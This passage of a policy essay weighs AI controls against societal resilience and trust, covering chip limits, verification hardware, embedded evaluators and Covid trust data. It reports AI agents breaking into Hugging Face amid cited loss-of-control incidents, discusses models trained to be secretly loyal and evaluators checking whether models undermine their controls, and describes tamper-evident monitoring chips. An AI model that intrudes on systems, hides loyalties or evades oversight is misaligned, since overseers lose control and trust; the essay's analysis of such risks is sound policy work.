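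*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that safeguards inside a model often lack the information needed to detect misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. The essay argues that email filters, browser protections and staff training are better ways to stop fraud.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose separate controls on chips, weights and access, so the phrase "single chokepoint" is not quite fair to them. But these controls share a weakness, because if someone publishes an equally capable model, it no longer matters how well a company guards its weights or checks its customers.

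Scattered defences work well when an attacker has to get past several of them in turn, but they may not keep a society safe when each institution is a separate target. If three independent barriers each stopped four out of five attempts, fewer than 1% would get through. Hospitals are separate targets, so if 950 out of 1,000 fixed a flaw, an attacker could still choose among the other 50. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with too little protection. Resilience therefore depends heavily on whether the least prepared institutions receive help.

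The most serious difficulty with Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal is political, as they acknowledge. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American federal government is bad at all of this after decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions. Restrictions on a few companies look attractive partly because the president can impose them alone. A supporter of the control-first view could conclude that a government with so little capacity should choose these simpler restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that if control gains only a few months, the government will need that capacity anyway.

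### Could control buy more time?

Tighter chip limits might lengthen the lag. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones and argues that their developers could not keep up without American help, including chips. If that is right, closing the remaining routes to those chips would slow the companies that publish the most capable open-weight models.

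The same source gives a reason to doubt that the gain would be very large. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China. If compute were all that mattered, and the amount needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, China would be about two and a half years behind. The comparison is crude, because a country's total compute is not the same as the amount its developers can use in one training run. But it suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the difference in other ways. DeepSeek, for instance, is known for getting more out of fewer chips.

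A cap on frontier training would instead help by delaying new capabilities, though it would not stop existing ones from spreading. If American companies stopped at their present level and others continued, the others would soon catch up. A cap that bound every country, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, would give defenders more time before the next danger appeared, but they could use that time only if they knew roughly what to expect.

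Some attacks may favour the attacker however well society prepares, and biological attacks are the most worrying example. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in hours. For a vaccine, scientists have to develop it, factories have to make it and health workers have to give it to people one at a time, all while the virus spreads. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker must first obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make those steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening also relies on a chokepoint, but it restricts materials rather than AI models.

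If that screening failed and no vaccine could arrive in time, a longer buffer would only postpone the disaster. Preventing it would require permanently keeping the capability from dangerous people, which becomes more intrusive as training gets cheaper. The biological case is therefore a good reason to delay releasing models that help with such weapons, and to use the delay to control the materials. Resilience is still necessary, because nobody can be sure that the delay will last.

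### From resilience to welfare and trust

Because capabilities leak, a safe transition needs resilience, at least against misuse. That requires state capacity and local institutions with enough money and staff to protect themselves. The simplest control-first view leaves this out, since supervising a handful of companies would not replace a hospital's old software. But this does not mean that the transition needs income support or high public trust. A government could pay for secure hospitals, backup power and DNA screening while giving almost nothing to the unemployed. Most patients would never know that a hospital had fixed its software, so the repair would not depend on their opinion of the government.

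The argument that resilience requires public trust needs the further premise that important defences fail unless many people cooperate voluntarily. This is more plausible for vaccination than for software repairs. Many technical defences need a narrower kind of trust between organisations. For example, a hospital is more likely to report a break-in promptly if it expects the responsible agency to help it rather than punish it.

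The case for income support needs a premise about how economic loss affects a society's ability to protect itself. Bernardi and colleagues come close to supplying one when they warn that a major disruption of the labour market could cause mass dissatisfaction and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. They also note that compensation could leave people who lose their jobs to AI better off financially than before. In their framework, compensation would remedy job loss but would not directly stop a cyberattack or an epidemic. It would be necessary for safety if, without it, people who had lost their incomes could not afford to follow emergency measures, or if their anger led governments to neglect or dismantle defences against such threats.

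## Can control work if people do not trust those who exercise it?

Controls on models and chips, which allow more time for these defences, vary in how much they depend on the public. Some need only a few firms to cooperate, while others need the cooperation of millions of people.

### Whose cooperation each control needs

| Control | Who has to cooperate | How many | What they can do if they distrust the authorities |
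|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips | Chip makers and their largest customers | A handful of firms | Lobby, sue or sell through middlemen |
| Audits of training runs | Developers and data-centre owners | Dozens | Hide a run or tell inspectors as little as possible |
| Identity checks on users | Anyone who wants to use a powerful model | Millions | Borrow an account or switch to an open-weight model |
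| Ban on open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Unknown, in every country | Keep a copy and share it privately |

Public trust becomes more necessary further down the table because the authorities have fewer other ways to make people comply. Inspectors can visit every chip maker, and a court can ruin one that cheats. The police cannot search millions of homes in a free country, so a ban on keeping a model would work only if most owners obeyed it because they thought it reasonable.

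Identity checks need less trust than the number of users suggests, because a few companies carry them out and deny access to anyone who refuses. Banks do the same, and hardly anyone opens an account because they trust the financial regulator. But identity checks for AI work only until an open-weight model of similar ability is available, and the users whom the authorities most want to identify will probably be among the first to switch.

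A ban on open weights also depends on timing. Before a model is public, governments need the cooperation of perhaps a dozen developers, some of them in China, but afterwards they need the cooperation of everyone with the hardware to run it. MIRI's draft agreement, which limits privately held chips, would fall somewhere in between. The control-first view is therefore strongest for chips and unpublished models.

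### When the danger is the person in charge

If a control works without the public's cooperation, a government that the public has reason to fear can use it too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. In the past, people who seized power needed helpers, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and those helpers could refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check.

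Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to such a coup. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that openly obey him rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the government might then install it without knowing about that loyalty. Or a small group could have sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

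Strict controls make sole access more likely. If only one government project may train the most capable models, and its security keeps everyone else out, whoever runs the project has the sole access that someone plotting to seize power would need. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest capabilities, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and clear rules against AI that helps anyone take power unlawfully. They do not conclude that developers should publish their weights, and a government could adopt all of these proposals and still keep the weights from terrorists. Their case is therefore much stronger against control by a single body than against control in general.

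Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the danger is greatest if the work is secret. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expects companies to keep advanced AI secret for longer because they will fear a public backlash and faster competition, even while they use it to build stronger AI. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

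Kokotajlo also explains why a company with bad intentions would want to tell the president about its project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already shared the secret would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The wartime American atomic bomb project is a precedent for this kind of secrecy. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

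That history helped change Kokotajlo's mind. He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but he now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out what American companies are doing. He proposes that companies publish the abilities of their internal models once these pass set benchmark scores, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models. Companies would also publish a safety case, a written argument that their systems are not endangering anyone, and employees could criticise it publicly without permission. The weights would stay secret. He says he is not confident in these particular policies, and accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner.

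A reader commented on the essay that informing the government would only move power from the developers to the president, because nobody has a reliable way to let humanity as a whole decide what such a system should do. This is a good objection to telling only the White House, but it is weaker if Congress, judges, journalists and rival companies find out at the same time and can act on what they learn.

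In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, and may be unable to restrain it if it starts to act as fast as AI allows. If a president told human tax inspectors to pursue his opponents, some might leak the order or resign, whereas AI inspectors would do neither.

One response is to train models to refuse such orders. Barak supports giving models a good character but thinks this would fail as the main safeguard. A model in a classified system has little information about the outside world, so it may be unable to tell whether its task is part of a power grab. He also considers it undemocratic for a company to design models that would leak state secrets on their own judgement. He would rather use AI to help those already responsible for overseeing the government. Officials can overwhelm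 a human investigator with documents, but an AI can read them all. Its operators can also erase its memory afterwards, so it could examine secrets that no human investigator would be allowed to see. He wants the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models too.

Besides a strong model, a congressional committee would need the legal power to demand documents. The model would also have to come from a supplier that the executive did not control, since a monitor secretly loyal to the executive would be worse than none. Wider access to models also brings some risk of misuse, which Barak would address by having AI monitor how people use them. A North Korean intelligence officer might risk a request if the worst he could expect was a refusal, but would be more careful if it could expose his whole plan. Barak would let only AI monitors see users' data, under strict rules about what they may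 report. Users would have to believe that the company followed those rules, so this form of control needs a good deal of public trust.

### How enemies verified nuclear agreements

Supporters of the control-first view can reply that arms control never depended on trust. In 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah, and American inspectors beside one in the Russian town of Votkinsk, to check what left the plants, so each government could rely on its own inspectors rather than the other's word.

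International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors can check civilian nuclear programmes without having to trust the plants' operators. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. They look for missing amounts as small as eight kilograms of plutonium, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb, and try to find the loss early enough for other countries to respond.

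These checks reduced how much governments needed to trust one another, but governments still had to trust that the inspectors were competent and were not working for the other side. The inspectors also had to look in the right places. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. They had missed it because their job was to check only what Iraq declared. Many states have since given inspectors wider access.

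Other governments also have to act on what inspectors find. In the early 1990s the IAEA concluded that North Korea's plutonium figures were inconsistent and reported this to the United Nations Security Council. Years of negotiations and threats followed, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A favorable report does not guarantee that an agreement will last, either. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying with the limits in its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018.

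### What countries received for accepting controls

Inspections can show a government whether others are complying, but countries also need a reason to accept the restrictions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required most members to forgo nuclear weapons while allowing five to keep theirs. In return, Article IV recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed those able to share equipment and knowledge to do so. In Article VI, all members promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers neglected this promise, and India never joined a treaty it considered discriminatory. Barak warns that a pause in AI development could entrench the leading laboratories in a similar way. He thinks the bargain was worth it for nuclear weapons but may be harder to justify for AI, which has far more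 peaceful uses.

Money made a large difference to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India had little reason to give up cheap refrigerants when richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of replacing machinery in a refrigerator factory. Rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the fund. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply, and countries that stayed outside faced trade restrictions. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

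The ozone agreement was also unusually easy to check, because scientists anywhere could sample the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Nobody can detect an AI model's abilities by sampling the air. Companies also already had substitutes for many of the banned chemicals, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might lose a decisive economic or military advantage, so a fund for AI would probably have to offer much more.

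*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a leading country could give another access to its models by letting it run them on special chips. The recipient could use the models privately, and the leading country could not take them away. But the chips would prevent the recipient from copying the models or removing their safeguards. This would be closer to Article IV than to a cash payment, and it might persuade countries to accept controls they would otherwise see as a way of keeping them behind.

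### Can a chip replace a trusted inspector?

The special chips are part of a broader proposal by Petrie and colleagues for checking whether countries comply with AI agreements. Countries may be unwilling to let foreign inspectors study their AI systems, because the inspectors could learn how to copy them. A neutral inspector could report only whether a country was complying, but the researchers think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers trusted. They want the hardware to do this instead. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could monitor everything going in and out. This processor could confirm that a country had used less than an agreed amount of compute to train a model, without revealing the exact amount or how the model worked. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it used to sign its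 reports, so nobody would believe any later ones.

Countries would still have to trust the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points to long-standing suspicions that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Rival countries might therefore insist on designing the device together and justifying every choice to one another. Alternatively, each side could build its own processor for the device, and the device would shut down if the two processors gave different results. An international body would watch the factories and test a random sample of the finished devices.

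Suppose a cheat slips *n* compromised devices into production, and inspectors test a random fraction *p* of all devices and recognise every compromised one they test. Their chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they test one device in 1,000, that chance is 63% when 1,000 devices are compromised and 95% when 3,000 are. That would deter someone who needed thousands of chips for a secret training run. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model, and random testing at that rate would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. The inspectors would have to rely on other defences, such as guards, seals and intelligence work.

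Aarne and Petrie also consider whether two rival powers would keep to such an agreement. They find that cheating may not be worthwhile if three conditions hold: cheating first gives no more than about a 75% chance of winning the race, victory is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and an uncontrolled race carries at least about a 10% risk of catastrophe. A simplified calculation shows why the last condition matters. In it, the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, defeat 0 and catastrophe −1.

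- With no risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is better than keeping the agreement.
- With a 10% risk, it is worth 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1, or about 0.91, so keeping the agreement is better.
- With a 1% risk, it is worth about 1.10, and cheating pays again.

This calculation depends on how much risk leaders believe there is. A president who dismissed warnings of catastrophe would have a reason to cheat even if the devices worked perfectly. Verification can show him what his rival is doing, but he also needs advisers he trusts on AI risk.

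Petrie and colleagues expect the technology to take several years. It would cover only the largest AI systems, and a chip, like the safeguards inside a model, could not detect a user's intent. They add that simpler checks might be enough if countries trusted one another more. Trust would then save time and money even where it was not necessary.

The devices could also increase a government's power over its own citizens. In one version, a chip would work only with a current licence from the government, which could shut down a newspaper's or an opponent's computers by refusing to renew it. Aarne and Petrie would reduce the risk by leaving out such powers, or by letting any one of several major states issue the licence. Even without these powers, the devices would verify only what two governments had promised each other. Both governments could keep to a limit on training runs and still use their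 existing models to spy on their citizens.

### Why distrust can lead to more regulation

People who distrust the state may still want it to have more control over AI. *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer, studied regulation in general. It found that countries where fewer people said that most others could be trusted tended to have more regulation. People in these countries wanted the government to do more, even though they knew it was corrupt.

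In their explanation, citizens who expect most factory owners to pollute when they can get away with it will want strict rules on who may open a factory. The officials who enforce the rules come from the same society, so many of them will take bribes. Citizens may still prefer corrupt officials to owners whom nobody controls. Where rules and bribes are everywhere, people also have less reason to behave honestly, which keeps trust low. A society in which most people expect honesty can continue to have few rules and little corruption.

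For AI, this suggests that distrust of companies could help get strict controls adopted, which weakens the claim that controls require trust from the start. But the same distrust could make the controls worse. An agency that voters accept only as the lesser evil may give licences to politically connected companies, or punish one developer and overlook another. Mallaby already sees this kind of arbitrariness in how officials handled Mythos.

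Aghion and colleagues did not study AI, and their main measure was trust in other people, not in governments or experts. Differences between countries may also have causes that their model leaves out. Still, their work is a good reason not to treat public demand for AI regulation as a sign of confidence in the regulator.

Even if distrust produces bad controls, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, thinks that raising trust is the wrong aim. She wants institutions to become trustworthy and people to trust only those who are honest, competent and reliable. People need evidence to judge whether an institution meets that standard. She warns that publishing huge amounts of information may not help, because people still need a way to check and question it.

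Under O'Neill's standard, outsiders must be able to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. This is a useful test of the arrangements in place in late 2026.

### Oversight by invitation in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in led to new promises of outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

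Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything, since some information would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see more than the public can and report their conclusions, starting in October with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

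That last right is valuable by O'Neill's standard, because readers who cannot see the missing information can at least learn that an independent expert objects to its removal. But most evaluators do not have it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything. Reuters had also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

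Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners work for the state and that a bank cannot choose more agreeable ones. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, which experts quoted by NDTV regard as a threat to independence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

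The access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An engineer who fears for her job is unlikely to come forward if OpenAI will be told. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

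Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's account of its terms, under which Apollo cannot publish something it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will be able to set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract with OpenAI, because the company's own researchers will be its main readers.

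OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board will review the audits and make the company fix any problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that nobody can formally enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

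CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to have its auditor and internal team by the end of the year and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. It also aims to hold the first meeting of its board committee by that January date. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, and a company that misses one will be expected to explain why. But an audit is useful only if someone acts on it, and the accord gives that job to independent members of the company's own board. Their independence may help, but they also answer to the shareholders, who could lose money if the company delays a new model.

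Public authorities have more power to act. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, but if the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to produce the internal messages that its invited evaluators cannot see.

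## What do past emergencies and current surveys show about trust?

If controls on AI failed and someone used it to start an epidemic, millions of people would have to cooperate to contain the disease. Covid-19 offers the best evidence on whether trust affects how people behave in an epidemic, because almost every country faced the same virus within a few months.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

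Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to explain why some countries had far more infections than others between January 2020 and September 2021. They first adjusted infection rates for conditions that governments cannot easily change: the season, income per person, population density, the share of people living below 100 metres, and a rough measure of earlier exposure to related viruses. This gave an estimate of the infection rate each country would have had under average conditions. They separately adjusted the fatality rate, the share of infected people who died, mainly for age.

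They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 indicators, one at a time. With so many indicators, some would probably correlate with the rates by chance, so they accepted a result only if its p-value was below 0.0018, the usual 0.05 divided by 28. They measured trust between people as the share of World Values Survey respondents who said that most people can be trusted. For trust in government, they combined answers from that survey and the Gallup World Poll.

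Countries with more of either kind of trust had fewer infections. To show the size of the difference, Bollyky and colleagues assumed that trust caused it and considered a scenario in which every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile.

- With Danish levels of trust in government, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%).
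- With Danish levels of trust between people, it would have had 40.3% fewer (24.3% to 51.4%).

Neither kind of trust was significantly linked to the fatality rate, so trust seems to have mattered for whether people caught the virus but not for whether they survived it.

Preparedness scores from evaluations organised by the World Health Organization and from the Global Health Security Index predicted neither infection rates nor death rates. Both sets of scores rate formal capacity, such as a country's ability to detect and respond to an outbreak. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly but had low adjusted rates of infection and death. Bollyky and colleagues think the scores don't capture poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. A country with an AI testing agency and a detailed emergency plan could likewise still respond badly.

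These results support the social-foundations view less than they first appear to, partly because the larger effect came from trust between people rather than trust in institutions. A government could make its AI regulator competent and honest without making neighbours trust one another. The two may be connected, since trust between people was lowest where corruption and income inequality were high, but this is only a correlation. About 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained after accounting for both kinds of trust.

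### How strong is the evidence?

Countries where people trust one another differ from other countries in many ways. For example, they may have more generous sick pay or more jobs that people can do from home. Because Bollyky and colleagues tested each indicator separately, their results for trust may partly reflect these other differences. They say their study was not designed to identify causes.

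It is also unclear what trusting people did differently. In richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, higher trust went with higher vaccination rates. But trust was already linked to infections in the first ten months, before there were vaccines. People's movements fell more in less corrupt countries, but the study reports no such link for trust. People in high-trust countries may have worn masks more often or isolated more carefully when ill.

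Surveys of individuals help fill this gap. Bollyky and colleagues cite research from the Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance and accept vaccines. Surveys in Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland found similar patterns during the 2009 influenza pandemic. This is more direct evidence of how people behaved, although those who trust the government may also exaggerate how well they followed its advice.

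The infection figures are estimates from a model that used deaths, hospital records, reported cases and antibody surveys. For Afghanistan, the estimate was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 507 to 1,111. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more fully. This can make those countries look worse than they are, which might hide a benefit of preparedness. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, but perhaps not completely. A 2023 analysis in BMJ Global Health, by several of the same researchers as the 2024 study, found that countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for under-reporting and age. The finding that formal capacity made no difference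 is therefore less secure than the finding on trust.

Later work supports the finding on trust. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that among mainly advanced countries, deaths were lower where people trusted the government or one another more. Many of the countries and most of the period are the same as in the earlier study, so this confirmation is not fully independent. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower mortality in the parts of the country where social trust was higher. Comparing places within one country removes some of the differences between nations. All three studies are correlational. Together they make it likely that trust helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

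### When governments relied on enforcement

China kept infections very low with closed borders, mass testing, compulsory quarantine and lockdowns. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that it had about one infection per 1,000 people up to September 2021, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide. In 2022 the more contagious Omicron variant made the policy much harder to sustain. The authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for about two months. Protests broke out in several cities that November, and in early December the government dropped most of its controls.

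About a third of people over 80 had not completed a basic course of vaccination. The virus infected most of the population within roughly two months. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals between early December and mid-January, while some outside researchers estimated well over a million deaths in total.

Enforcement gave China nearly three years, including about two in which vaccines existed, but the state left many of the people at greatest risk unprotected. Toner's adaptation buffers could fail in the same way if governments restrict AI models but do not use the time to strengthen hospitals and power grids. However, China is a poor test of whether control works without trust, because Chinese people report high trust in their institutions. In a comparison that included China, Casey found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than high-trust societies,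 though his data end before China lifted its controls.

In Peru, enforcement failed much sooner. The government imposed a strict lockdown in March 2020 and sent soldiers and police to enforce it. Many Peruvians lived on what they earned each day, so they kept going out to work and to crowded markets. The government offered emergency payments, but some people had to queue at banks to collect them. Bollyky and colleagues list Peru among the countries with high infection and fatality rates after adjustment. Peruvians also had little confidence in their government, but it is hard to separate the effect of distrust from that of poverty, because even people who believed the official warnings might have gone to work to feed their families.

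### Would trust matter in an AI emergency?

Limits on chips need the cooperation of only a few firms, so the pandemic is weak evidence about whether governments could enforce them. It is much more relevant to harms that those limits fail to prevent.

An engineered epidemic would again require people to isolate, report their contacts and accept vaccines. A cyberattack that cut off electricity for weeks would require them to save water, leave fuel for hospitals and avoid hoarding food. Trust between people could matter as much here as trust in the government, because someone who expects her neighbours to empty the shops has a reason to stock up before they do.

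Fear might replace trust in some cases. Covid-19 killed about 3.4 of every 1,000 people it infected, according to Bollyky and colleagues. If a disease killed one in five, many people would stay at home whatever they thought of the government. But nurses, lorry drivers and power-station workers would still have to go to work, and would need to believe that their protective equipment worked and that someone would look after their families if they fell ill.

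People would also need to know which instructions were genuine. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 70% of respondents across 47 countries had difficulty trusting online information because they could not tell whether AI had produced it. An attacker could exploit this by sending false evacuation orders in a minister's voice. During the Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households daily and find people who were ill. Messengers people know in person are harder to fake, and even an unpopular government can recruit them. This is one reason to doubt that high trust in national government is strictly necessary.

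### Trust in AI and its governors today

Surveys ask about several kinds of trust, which are easy to confuse. Gillespie and colleagues asked 48,340 people how willing they were to trust AI systems, and counted anyone at least "somewhat willing". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes two surveys about trust in governments. The pollster Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about trust in governments to regulate AI effectively.

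The public relations firm Edelman runs surveys on trust. Edelman (2025) asked people in five countries whether they embraced the growing use of AI. Edelman (2026) measured general trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in 28 countries, without reference to AI.

| Subject of the question | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to trust AI systems | November 2024 to January 2025 | 68% | 41% |
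| Trust in own government to regulate AI responsibly | March to April 2025 | No figure | 31% |
| Trust in own government to regulate AI effectively | Spring 2025 | No figure | 44% |
| Embracing the growing use of AI | Published November 2025 | 54% | 17% |
| Average trust in business, government, media and NGOs | Published 2026 | 80% | 47% |

The American figure of 31% was the lowest in the Ipsos results, where the average was 54% and Singapore's figure was the highest at 81%. Pew's US figure for the same spring was 13 points higher. Pew's use of "effectively" where Ipsos used "responsibly" may explain part of the difference, and the two organisations also used different samples and methods. An argument about whether Americans trust their government with AI should therefore not rely heavily on a single percentage.

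The gap between China and the United States is too large and consistent to dismiss in this way. It also appeared in an earlier Edelman survey, in which 72% of Chinese people and 32% of Americans trusted AI, according to Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023). Gillespie and colleagues found a similar contrast in people's confidence that the government and large technology companies would develop and use AI in the public's best interests. More than 90% of Chinese respondents had at least moderate confidence in the companies, compared with no more than 60% of Americans. Most Chinese respondents also had at least moderate confidence in their government, while at least half of Americans had little or none.

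The Chinese sample was not typical of the country, however. About 76% of respondents had a university degree, only 10% were over 65 instead of the expected 17%, and they were more urban than the population as a whole. The differences between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, but these controls could not correct for respondents who were afraid to criticise the state. Although the survey was anonymous, some people in China may have doubted that it was.

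A government that its own citizens trust to regulate AI may not be trusted abroad. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 27% of people trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. An international AI agency run by China or the United States would therefore start with little public trust in most of these countries.

Americans' low trust has not made them oppose regulation. In another survey that Stanford HAI reports, 41% expected that federal AI rules would not go far enough, 27% expected them to go too far, and about a third were unsure. This fits Aghion and colleagues' finding that distrustful people may want more regulation.

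The kind of trust that mattered most during Covid-19 may be scarce. Edelman's 2026 survey found that 70% of people are unwilling or hesitant to trust someone whose values, background or view of the facts differs from their own, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The question is narrower than the one Bollyky and colleagues used, so the answers are not comparable, but an emergency would require people to cooperate despite these differences.

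### Why people use what they do not trust

People's answers about trust are a weak guide to what they do. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 54% were wary of trusting AI, yet 66% used it regularly. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%. In the United States, use at work rose from 37% to 66%, but trust in AI at work hardly changed. An employee may distrust a chatbot and still use it because it saves her an hour or because her colleagues do.

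Trust has some connection with behaviour. The correlation between trusting AI at work and using it often was 0.46, so differences in trust account for about a fifth of the variation in use. Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts the health ministry might still accept a vaccine because her doctor recommends it, while someone who expresses trust might refuse to stay at home for a month without pay.

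Rules also have limited influence. Employees whose companies had banned generative AI were the most likely to report misuse, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools. At these companies 67% reported misuse, compared with 33% at companies with no policy. The bans did not necessarily cause this, since companies with more sensitive data may be more likely to impose a ban, and staff who know a rule may be more aware of breaking it. But the figures are discouraging for any control on AI that depends on millions of people obeying a rule in private.

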